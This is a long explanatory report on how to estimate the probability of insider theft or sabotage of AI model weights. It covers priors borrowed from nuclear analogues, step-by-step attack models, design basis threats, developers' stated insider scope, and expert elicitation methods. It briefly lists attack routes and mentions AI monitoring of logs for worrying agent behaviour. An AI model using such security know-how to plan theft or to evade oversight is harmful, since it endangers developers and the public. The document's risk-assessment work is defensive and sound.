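| Access | Similar: the attacker usually has to be on site | More exposed: some staff can reach weights over a network |
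| Screening | More exposed: no US federal rule requires checks on everyone with access | More exposed, for the same reason |
| Value of the target | Similar: both are expensive and hard to replace quickly | More exposed: a buyer saves the cost of training and can use the model at once |
| Ease of copying | Does not apply | More exposed: the original stays in place |
| Reversibility of damage | Safer: new servers can replace the old ones, with no radiation to clean up | More exposed: nobody can recall a stolen copy |
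| Attacker interest | Unclear | More exposed: foreign states have an obvious use for the weights |

Nuclear plants are a fair analogue for destructive attacks on AI facilities, though the damage at a nuclear plant can be harder to reverse. Reversibility affects the rate as well as the harm, because an attack counts only if it passes the severity threshold. If the threshold is losing a large share of computing capacity for more than a month, a company with spare servers will have fewer attacks that count. A weight of about 0.1 seems defensible for nuclear plants, provided that the attacks on them were of similar severity.

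For theft, almost every difference makes AI facilities look more exposed. The exceptions are that few employees need to read the full model weights and that copying terabytes of data gives the defender a chance to notice. These do not offset the other differences, so a weight above 0.01 would be hard to justify.

Lowering the weight does not correct for these differences, though. It moves the estimate towards 0.83 percent, the figure from the AI record alone, whatever the reason for the mismatch. A lower weight would raise the estimate even if AI facilities were safer than the analogue. An assessor who believes that AI facilities are more exposed should first adjust the analogue's rate and then use the weight to account for any remaining doubt about how well the analogue fits. For example, if weaker screening makes attacks three times as frequent, the ten attacks become 30, and the estimate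 at a weight of 0.1 rises from 0.07 to 0.17 percent.

The assessor should write down the weight and the reasons for it before calculating the result. Otherwise, someone could pick 0.001 to justify a larger security budget or 0.1 to justify a smaller one, and use the formula to defend either choice. The assessor can check the weight by converting the older industry's record into equivalent years at AI facilities. A weight of 0.1 means that 20,000 years at the older industry's sites are as informative as 2,000 years at AI facilities. An assessor who finds that hard to believe should choose a lower weight.

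Even with a carefully chosen prior, an estimate can fall too far when no cases are observed. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused them in 0.15 percent of patients, and they used that rate as the prior mean. But they gave the prior only as much weight as data from 28 patients, so the estimate fell to 0.022 percent, about a seventh of the old rate. If the new dye had been as dangerous as the old one, there would still have been a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Such a likely result should not have lowered the estimate so much, which is a sign that the prior was too weak.

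### Facilities, companies or people

The calculations so far count facilities, but an assessor could also count companies or people with access. Suppose five companies own the 20 sites and 2,000 people have access to them. Three years without an attack then make 60 facility-years, 15 company-years or 6,000 person-years. Jeffreys' method gives a yearly rate of 0.83 percent per facility, 3.3 percent per company or 0.008 percent per person. All three rates work out to the same industry-wide figure of one attack every six years.

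The choice starts to matter when the industry changes. Suppose next year there are 40 sites and 2,500 people with access, but still five companies.

| Unit | Units next year | Attacks expected in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | 40 | 0.33, or one every 3 years |
| Company | 5 | 0.17, or one every 6 years |
| Person with access | 2,500 | 0.21, or one every 5 years |

The rate should be measured per unit of whatever the risk grows with, which means per facility for physical destruction and per person for theft of secrets. Measuring it per company makes sense when one successful thief can take everything of value, because a second copy of the same weights in another building adds less risk than a second model would.

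The choice of unit also changes what an analogue contributes. Suppose that each site in the older industry had 500 people with access, while each AI site has 100. The analogue's ten attacks are then spread over 10 million person-years. At a weight of 0.01, counting people gives an estimate of 0.06 percent per AI site, compared with 0.23 percent when counting sites. Neither calculation is wrong, but the lower figure assumes that a site with a fifth of the staff has a fifth of the risk. That is plausible if attacks start with an unhappy employee, but much less so if they start with a foreign intelligence service that needs only one recruit.

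The assessor must also decide when to start counting. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates when AI might match human abilities, lists four inputs to this kind of estimate: the start time, the chance of the event in the first trial, the number of imaginary successes and the definition of a trial. If the sites held no model worth attacking in the first of the three years, only 40 facility-years count, and the Jeffreys estimate rises from 0.83 to 1.25 percent. When no start date is clearly right, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends trying several and averaging the results.

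## Analysing an attack step by step

Analysts can break an attack into steps and estimate each one, instead of borrowing a rate from another industry. An insider must have access, decide to attack, and get past the defences. An AI company can count the people with access and test its defences, but nobody can observe how often employees decide to attack. Some analysts estimate that step as well as they can and multiply their estimate by those for the other steps. Others assume that an attack is under way and assess only what follows.

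### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that 2,000 people at a company have access to the weights of a dangerous model. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting to steal them, and an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the standard one:

> 2,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.2 = 0.04 successful thefts a year

An expected 0.04 thefts a year is one theft every 25 years on average. If the company cuts access from 2,000 people to 200, the expected number falls to 0.004 a year, or one theft every 250 years. The company can see this benefit without knowing the attempt rate, because cutting access tenfold cuts expected thefts tenfold whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

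This holds only if the people who lose access were as dangerous as those who keep it. The 200 who remain are probably the engineers who know the systems best, so their attempts may succeed more often. The reduction is also smaller if outsiders recruit insiders. Suppose that half of the example's 0.2 attempts a year come from employees acting for their own reasons, and half from a foreign intelligence service that will find someone to approach however short the access list is. Cutting the list reduces the employees' own attempts from 0.1 to 0.01 a year but leaves the recruited attempts at 0.1. Thefts then fall from 0.04 to 0.022 a year, a cut of 45 percent instead of 90.

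### How errors compound

Multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27 either way, ranging from 0.0015 to about 1.1 thefts a year. But all three errors are unlikely to be in the same direction. If they are independent, and each input has a 90 percent chance of being within its threefold range, the answer has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, which narrows the range to 0.006 to 0.27. This assumes that each input is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. With six such inputs, the factor would be about 15.

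The uncertainty also raises the expected number of thefts. If 0.04 is the middle of the range, the average is about 0.08, because the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones. An assessor who multiplies three middle estimates to get the expected number would therefore underestimate it by about half.

A more serious mistake is to treat the steps as unrelated. Suppose a thief has to get past three controls, and each one, tested separately on all insiders, stops 80 percent of them. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 suggests that 0.8 percent would get past all three. But perhaps one insider in ten is an expert who beats any control 90 percent of the time, while the rest do so about 12 percent of the time. Each control, tested separately, would still stop 80 percent of insiders, but about 7.5 percent would get past all three. The people who reach the second control are mostly those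 who were good enough to beat the first, so its success rate should be estimated for them.

Estimates based on long chains of steps also tend to be too low. Eight steps with a 70 percent chance each give the attacker a 6 percent chance overall, but the real chance is higher if the attacker can skip three of the steps or take a different route. A good model therefore has to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route and then add up the results across routes.

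### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) estimated the chance that terrorists would acquire a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, and set off a bomb somewhere in the world.

His example has two groups capable of such an attack. Each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or material, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. There are four routes to choose from:

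| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft involving insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

An attempt therefore acquires a weapon or material 20 percent of the time. Bunn gave the group a 40 percent chance of then producing a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it, so each attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the probability of an explosion is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over a decade.

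Bunn's row for insiders accounts for almost half of the successful acquisitions. It includes joint operations by insiders and outsiders, because those also require someone to recruit an employee. The row has little historical support. Several insiders had stolen nuclear material, but none of the confirmed thefts appeared to have been a terrorist group's idea. In the closest case, which came out at a trial in 2003, a Russian businessman offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. That case may have had a link to terrorists.

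Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to the result. The known record contained three to six attempts by two groups in fifteen years, or 10 to 20 percent per group per year. Bunn used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With 15 percent, the ten-year probability would be about 16 percent. Bunn calculated that if the 30 percent stayed the same but the success rates of all four routes and the chance of producing a working bomb were halved, the ten-year probability would fall to 8 percent.

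The 29 percent matched the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 poll of security experts. Bunn said this was chance, but Graham Allison, a Harvard colleague, cited the two figures together in The Washington Times' *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?* (2008). The match only weakly supports the estimate, because other plausible inputs would have given 8 or 16 percent. Allison also cited the physicist Richard Garwin, who had told Congress that the risk was 20 percent a year. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that this compounds to nearly 90 percent over a decade and put the yearly risk at about a tenth of Garwin's estimate, close to Bunn's figure.

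Bunn offered the numbers as one plausible example and invited readers to substitute their own. He thought the model was more useful for comparing policies. If better security halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, made black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to succeed and discouraged a fifth of the attempts, the ten-year probability would fall from 29 to 14 percent. He also noted that even a 1 percent chance per decade of a $4 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $40 billion, so people who rejected his 29 percent could still support many of his policies. A literature review by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a US research laboratory, quotes other modellers who similarly recommended looking for conclusions that do not depend much on particular input values.

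Bunn assumed in the model that a few groups make a few attempts at nuclear theft, wherever they see the best chance. Some earlier models instead gave every nuclear site a fixed probability of theft, so doubling the number of sites doubled the risk. If the main threat to model weights comes from a few foreign intelligence services, doubling the number of data centres does not double the number of attempts, but it does make it more likely that one of the sites has poor security.

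### Assuming the attempt

Security engineers often avoid estimating the attempt rate at all. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design and protect US nuclear weapons, uses this formula for physical protection:

> risk = P(attack) × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence

System effectiveness is the probability that the defences stop an attack once it has begun. Engineers usually calculate it as the chance of interrupting the attackers in time, multiplied by the chance of then defeating them. They often set P(attack) to 1 to calculate the conditional risk, which is the expected harm if someone attempts an attack.

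Suppose that a company's monitoring has a 70 percent chance of raising the alarm in time to stop a theft of weights, and that staff who receive the alarm have a 90 percent chance of stopping it. System effectiveness is 63 percent, so 37 percent of attempts succeed. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the conditional risk is $3.7 billion. Better monitoring that raised the chance of a timely alarm to 90 percent would roughly halve the conditional risk, to $1.9 billion, however often attempts occur.

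A company can also test these inputs, for example by asking trusted employees to attempt a mock theft, though no exercise can show how many employees would attempt a real one. In their guide for AI companies, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say that safety arguments based on access controls and monitoring are strongest when the company regularly tests those defences against simulated adversaries, because controls can fail in unforeseen ways.

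The formula suits intruders better than insiders. It describes an attack in which an alarm sounds, barriers slow the attackers and guards try to reach them in time. An insider may already be past the barriers and can spread the theft over months, as Leonid Smirnov did with the uranium he stole near Moscow. An insider can also wait whenever someone seems to be watching. An effectiveness figure based on mock break-ins would probably be too high for attacks by insiders.

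Conditional risk is also easy to misread. The $3.7 billion in the example is the expected harm per attempt, not the company's expected loss next year. Better monitoring prevents $180 million of expected harm a year if there is one attempt every ten years, but only $1.8 million if there is one every thousand years. A company that ranks its dangers by conditional risk alone will also spend most on the worst attack it can imagine, even if a lesser attack is a thousand times more likely.

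### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators assume an attack more formally, by defining a design basis threat. It specifies how many attackers a site must be able to defeat, their skills and equipment, and how much help they get from insiders. The operator must show that its guards, barriers and procedures can stop them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one design basis threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a bomb, and both include insiders. The Commission publishes the general outline but keeps the details confidential, so that attackers cannot plan to be slightly stronger than the guards expect. Since 2005, US law has required mock attacks on commercial nuclear plants at least once every three years.

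Some attackers fall outside the design basis threat. US rules do not require a nuclear power plant to have special defences against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending the country is the government's job. The division of responsibility between AI companies and the government is less clear.

The choice of which attacker to defend against depends on cost as well as likelihood. Bunn observed that simple, cheap measures are enough against one insider or a few lightly armed outsiders, but that protecting against large armed teams or conspiracies of several insiders is expensive and complicated. He said several countries were debating where to draw the line, and suggested that police and intelligence services could help by detecting the largest conspiracies before an attack. A regulator who excludes such a conspiracy is therefore judging how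 likely it is and who else will stop it.

### The dispute over threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security needed a way to compare the risks to thousands of possible targets. It relied heavily on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which resembles Sandia's but keeps the likelihood of an attack as a factor.

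In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published an influential criticism of the formula, objecting in part that analysts used it without allowing for connections between its three factors. In an invented example, a foreign intelligence service attempts one theft a year at one of ten AI sites. An attempt has a 5 percent chance of success at nine of the sites and an 80 percent chance at the tenth. The average vulnerability is 12.5 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 0.125 thefts a year. But a service that knows which site is weak will go there every time and succeed 0.8 times a year, more than six times as often. Making the weak site as secure as the others would reduce the figure to 0.05, while further spending on the other nine would not reduce it.

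Cox also argued that ranking targets by their scores is a poor way to divide a security budget, and that the scores are subjective and ambiguous. In 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the department's methods and reached a similar conclusion about multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. It accepted the three as a sensible way to break down a risk, but found that multiplying them was inadequate for terrorism because they are usually not independent and a change in one can feed back into the others.

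Bunn's own analysis accounted for some of this. He wrote that the weakest sites dominate the risk of nuclear theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and more likely to succeed there, and that groups probably make more attempts when success looks likely. With his numbers, halving the success rate of insider theft alone would reduce the ten-year probability from 29 to about 23 percent. If the groups responded by switching from insiders to the black market, the probability would fall only to about 25 percent, a third less of a reduction.

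Defenders of the formula reply that it does not require independence if the assessor uses the threat to one target, the vulnerability given an attack on that target, and the consequence given that the attack succeeds. The product is then correct by definition. In the example with ten sites, the threat is one attempt a year at the weak site and zero at the others, and the formula gives the right answer of 0.8. In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended a role for probabilistic methods but said that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. Models that treat attacker and defender as players in a game can represent a change of target directly, but they rely on assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, which are also guesses.

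The defenders are right about the mathematics, but their version is hard to apply because the assessor has to estimate the threat separately for each target and again after every change in the defences. In practice, people often fill in a spreadsheet once and then change only the vulnerability column. The same dispute has arisen over AI agents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report broke down the risk from misaligned AI models into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the breakdown is true by definition but doubted that anyone could measure the terms.

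How much the objection matters for human insiders depends on their motive. An engineer furious about a missed promotion attacks their own employer rather than looking for the weakest company, so multiplying an attempt rate by the chance of success is a fair approximation. Even then, weak monitoring may tempt someone who would otherwise have done nothing. An intelligence service can compare companies, employees and methods before it approaches anyone, so averages are much less reliable for state-directed theft. An assessor should calculate the two risks separately and, for state-directed theft, start from the easiest route a recruiter could find.

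### Which insiders developers plan for

No regulator sets a design basis threat for AI companies, but some companies publish their own version. Anthropic's is unusually explicit about insiders. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections it introduced for models that might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 put criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees within the scope of ASL-3 security, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders and insiders compromised by a state. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. It covered anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights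 or could request temporary access, so the standard left out the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than a theft. It also judged that the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of a theft did not significantly affect the risk.

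The first reason, about consequence, made sense for the threat Anthropic was considering. It is weaker for a model that would be dangerous if a single capable thief had it. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A hostile state would need only one copy of such a model.

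The second reason relies on the same multiplication as the example with 2,000 people, in which a short access list means few thefts. This reasoning works for employees who act on their own initiative, but a foreign service looking for a recruit would concentrate on those few people. The size of the group is also uncertain, because the exclusion could cover many more people than Anthropic's own engineers if it extends to staff at the cloud companies whose data centres run the models.

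In 2025, Anthropic argued that protection against sophisticated insiders was unnecessary. By February 2026, it was giving a different explanation for keeping them out of scope. In a risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote, it said that defending against them required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This explanation concerns what Anthropic was able to do, so it gives an assessor no reason to think that the excluded risk is small.

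Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The policy no longer lists the attackers in and out of scope for each level, because Anthropic came to regard fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would have to bind everyone up to the chief executive.

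This recommendation for the whole industry is much broader than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own, more modest plans include keeping or improving the existing ASL-3 protections, logging all critical AI development work, and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and AI agents. None of these plans specifies which insiders the company's security must be able to defeat.

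OpenAI has been less precise about which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, also quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it wrote that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. This includes insiders but does not specify how much access or foreign support they might have. Readers cannot conclude from it that OpenAI was better protected than Anthropic, which had at least named the people it was not defending against.

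More detailed reports would make both companies easier to assess. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including access to the weights and to versions of a model with fewer safeguards. They also ask for the results of security tests that simulate an insider with help from a foreign intelligence service. Because a malicious employee could learn from such details, they propose sending them in a confidential annex. A regulator could then replace the invented 2,000 people with real figures and have some evidence about the 20 percent chance of success. The guide also suggests reporting how many employees a company has flagged as a concern, but that number cannot replace the 1 in 10,000 because most of those employees will be innocent.

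## Asking experts for probabilities

Nobody can observe how often employees at AI companies decide to attack, but some people can estimate this better than others. Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services recruit, and security staff know about attempts that never became public. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from such people, in which everyone answers the same question without copying each other.

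### Running an elicitation

The assessor begins by choosing the experts. For theft of model weights, a panel of about a dozen might include security engineers from AI companies, former intelligence officers, investigators of insider crime, and forecasters who have a good record but know little about AI. Each group has its biases. Company staff may understate the risk to protect their employer or overstate it to get a larger budget, and investigators may overestimate it because they have spent their careers on cases where security failed. On a mixed panel, these biases are less likely to push the estimate in the same direction.

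Every expert then receives the same written definition of the target event and the same summary of known cases. It is better to leave out any starting rate the assessor has already calculated, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen.

In the questionnaire, experts give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then their best guess. People who start with a best guess often add a little on each side and end up with a range that is too narrow. For rare events, asking for frequencies also works better than asking for percentages. Most people would call both 0.1 percent and 1 percent "very unlikely", but the difference between one theft and ten thefts a year among 1,000 similar companies is obvious.

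The experts answer privately and write down their reasons. The organiser then shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ to find misunderstandings and missing evidence. The group does not have to agree. For example, one expert may have counted stolen documents as well as stolen weights, and another may know of a dismissal that never reached the press. Afterwards everyone revises their answer in private, so nobody has to defend their first guess or side with a senior colleague. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a common version of this procedure.

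The last step is to combine the answers, and the method can change the result a great deal. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of a theft at 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The mean is 2.2 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the expert who said 10. The median is 0.1 percent, and would be the same if that expert had said 90. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.25 percent, but it falls to zero if anyone answers zero. The assessor should choose a method before seeing the answers and publish the individual estimates along with the combined one.

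### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of "seed questions", whose answers the assessor knows and the experts do not. For insider risk, the assessor might ask how many employees a particular company dismissed last year for copying files.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. In the expert's judgment, the true answer should have a 5 percent chance of being below the low figure, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 5 percent chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert can expect about one true answer below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated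 expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored did.

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert C is badly overconfident, because half of the true answers fall outside ranges that should contain 90 percent of them. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since a range like "between zero and a million" is rarely wrong but not useful. Cooke's method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can exclude experts whose calibration is too poor.

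Suppose the three experts' ranges are equally narrow and they put the yearly probability of a theft at 0.2, 1 and 10 percent. The simple average is 3.7 percent. With Cooke's weights, the estimate is about 0.28 percent, because Expert C, who gave the 10 percent figure, gets almost no weight.

The main objection is that skill on seed questions may not carry over to an event that has never happened. Seed questions need known answers, so they mostly concern ordinary events. Someone can be good at estimating how many employees copy files but bad at estimating how often a foreign service recruits one of them. Twenty questions are also too few to show whether an expert can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Testing that directly would take thousands of forecasts of rare events.

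The objection does not make the test useless. People are probably overconfident on unfamiliar questions too, and a simple average assumes that Expert C deserves as much trust as Expert A. Statisticians still disagree about how much Cooke's weights improve on a simple average for questions left out of the scoring. For insider attacks, calculating both the weighted and the simple average seems sensible. If they differ as much as in the example, the assessor should find out why Expert C gave such a high figure before discarding it, because C may be the only person on the panel who has worked in counterintelligence.

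### Feasibility scores for attacks on AI companies

The largest published consultations on AI security asked experts which attacks are feasible, not how likely they are. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people for its report on protecting model weights: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

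From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack routes, which include exploiting out-of-date software, bribing or blackmailing employees, and getting an agent hired. Its five levels of attacker differ in the resources behind a single operation:

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
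| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

A company that meets the fifth security level could only "plausibly" claim to stop most attacks by the matching kind of attacker, which is a weaker standard than at the first four levels. Among third-level attackers, an insider acting alone has much less money than a criminal syndicate but much better access. An employee recruited or planted by a foreign state is part of a fourth- or fifth-level operation. A company that meets the third security level may therefore still be vulnerable to the state-directed insiders whom Martin and Mercer consider the most dangerous.

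The experts scored the feasibility of each route for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In later rounds, RAND showed them its tentative scores and asked for corrections, which may have kept their answers close to those scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The final scores roughly summarise where opinion centred and are not calculated averages. Opinions on ordinary hacking were fairly similar, but those on human intelligence (recruiting or manipulating people) varied widely, and a single score does not show that disagreement.

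Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method to algorithmic secrets. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. The participants filled in worksheets before the workshop, which is closer to the private first round of a formal elicitation. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. The list of routes grew to 44, with additions such as secrets that former employees remember and conversations in which a spy draws information out of an unsuspecting person.

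The experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels, even an amateur with $1,000. This is a good reason to train staff and limit what each person knows, but it does not mean that such attacks are likely. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score can therefore mean that almost everyone thought an attack was possible, even if nobody expected it to happen. Human intelligence threats also include employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference, which is not a deliberate insider attack.

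The 2024 scores come closer to probabilities, because RAND defined them as the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds. But RAND assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. The third-level score also describes whichever attacker at that level is best at the attack in question, who may be a criminal hacker rather than an insider.

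The yearly probability of a successful attack depends on the attempt rate as well as the success rate, and neither consultation estimated the attempt rate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also chose not to quantify the impact of stolen secrets, although they note that some forecasting studies, such as Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), have taken a quantitative approach.

### What "moderately likely" could mean

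In their study of tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne "assess insider threats as moderately likely," but they don't give a number or a time period. They reason that the threat of prosecution deters some insiders, but that legitimate access and knowledge of the systems make an attack more feasible for those who are motivated.

The phrase "insider attack on an AI facility" could refer to an attempt or a success, at one company or anywhere in the industry, next year or at some point in the next decade. It could also cover both sabotage and the much harder task of giving a model a hidden loyalty.

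People also interpret phrases like "a real possibility" very differently. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which readers took that phrase to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. The paper also recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good.

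An expert who calls an insider attack "moderately likely" could mean a 20 percent chance over ten years, which is about 2 percent a year, or an 80 percent chance next year. A company that read it the first way might add some monitoring, while one that read it the second way should probably stop training until it had changed who has access.

The phrase "moderately likely" is more informative as a ranking. Banerjee and Aarne call nation-states the most likely attackers and describe terrorist organisations, like insiders, as moderately likely to attempt an attack, though less likely than states to succeed. But the categories overlap, since a state may recruit an insider, and it is unclear which category such an attack would count towards. The ranking may be enough to persuade the US government to invest in defences, which is the study's purpose. To use the judgement in a calculation, an assessor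 would have to ask Banerjee and Aarne for a number, the event it refers to and the period it covers.

Numbers can mislead too, because readers may think that "3 percent" rests on more evidence than it does. Giving a range and a short account of how the experts arrived at it reduces that danger. Williams and colleagues also cite research in which precise forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories similar to verbal ones, because the rounding discarded some of what the experts knew.

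### Experts who doubted insider conspiracies

Nuclear security is a good example of how specialists can misjudge insiders. For *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (2014), Bunn and Harrell surveyed experts in 18 countries in 2012, most of whom managed security at a nuclear site or worked for a regulator. The experts rated possible attackers from 1 ("incredible") to 4 ("highly credible"). The average score was 3.1 for a single insider but only 1.9 for a small group of insiders working together.

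One American expert in the survey rated the threat of multiple insiders as highly credible, although Bunn and Sagan report that no one did. That answer disappears when the two American ratings are averaged into one figure for the country. Bunn and Sagan contrast the experts' doubts with a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the insider crimes examined. The figure comes from a 1990 RAND study of crimes that could resemble attacks on nuclear facilities.

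The 10 percent does not prove the experts wrong, because it is a share of crimes, like the figure for nuclear thefts, and not the probability that a crime will occur. If the yearly probability of an insider theft at a site were 0.1 percent and a tenth of such thefts involved several insiders, the yearly probability of a conspiracy there would be 0.01 percent. An expert could reasonably call that "modestly credible". But anyone who considers a single insider a highly credible threat has little reason to dismiss a group completely, as several experts did.

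Real cases also count against dismissing conspiracies. In 1998, according to Bunn and Sagan, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. They reportedly held both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

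If an AI company requires two people to approve a copy of the weights, a panel that assumes insiders never work together will treat the rule as almost perfect protection. Each expert should therefore estimate separately how often a second employee would join the thief, give in to threats or approve the request without looking.

Some of the disagreement in the survey arose because experts interpreted "credible" differently. When Bunn and Harrell asked about a lone outsider, some experts called the threat not credible because they thought their sites could easily stop one person. Others called it highly credible because lone attackers are common in society. The first group was judging how likely an attack was to succeed, and the second how likely someone was to attempt one, so their ratings could differ even if they agreed about both. A discussion between two rounds of estimates would probably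 have revealed this.

Experts' experience also seems to have influenced their answers. Experts from countries with recent, highly capable terrorist attacks found a wider range of threats credible than those from countries with little recent terrorism. Experts from Hungary and Kazakhstan dismissed almost everything on the list. They may have been right about their own countries, but people also tend to overlook dangers they have never seen, and most security staff at AI companies have never seen a serious insider attack.

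### Experts and superforecasters

Experts and forecasters can still disagree widely after a careful elicitation. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments or similar tests. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

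The median expert gave 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Over roughly 20 years, that works out to about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent.

It is hard to say which group to trust. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who consider a danger serious may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters have proved their skill, but mostly on questions that resolved within a few years and had more precedents, which is also the objection to Cooke's method. Both groups consider a catastrophe by 2045 unlikely, so reaching 2045 without one would hardly favour either group's estimate.

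Experts can give much the same probabilities as non-experts. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29 percent that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave a median of 30 percent.

The two groups in the 2024 study agreed much more about remedies. They considered six policies, such as a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis. The median expert thought all six together would cut the risk by 50 percent, and the median superforecaster said 42 percent. People who disagree about the size of the danger can therefore still give an assessor useful advice on which defences to choose.

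The disagreement still matters for deciding how much to spend, because by the experts' figures the same policies remove about six times as much risk. Halving a 5 percent risk removes 2.5 percentage points, while cutting a 1 percent risk by 42 percent removes about 0.4.

### Using the answers for AI

An elicitation on AI insiders could use the same approach. The panel could estimate the yearly probability of a theft, how much it would fall if a company halved the number of people with access to the weights, and how much it would rise if a foreign intelligence service were known to have approached staff at another AI company.

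Some of the questions should have answers within a year. For example, the experts could forecast whether the jury in the OpenAI recorder case will convict and how many employees AI companies will publicly accuse of stealing secrets in 2027. These questions are closer to the subject of insider attacks than most seed questions are, and the results would show which experts deserve more weight in the next round.

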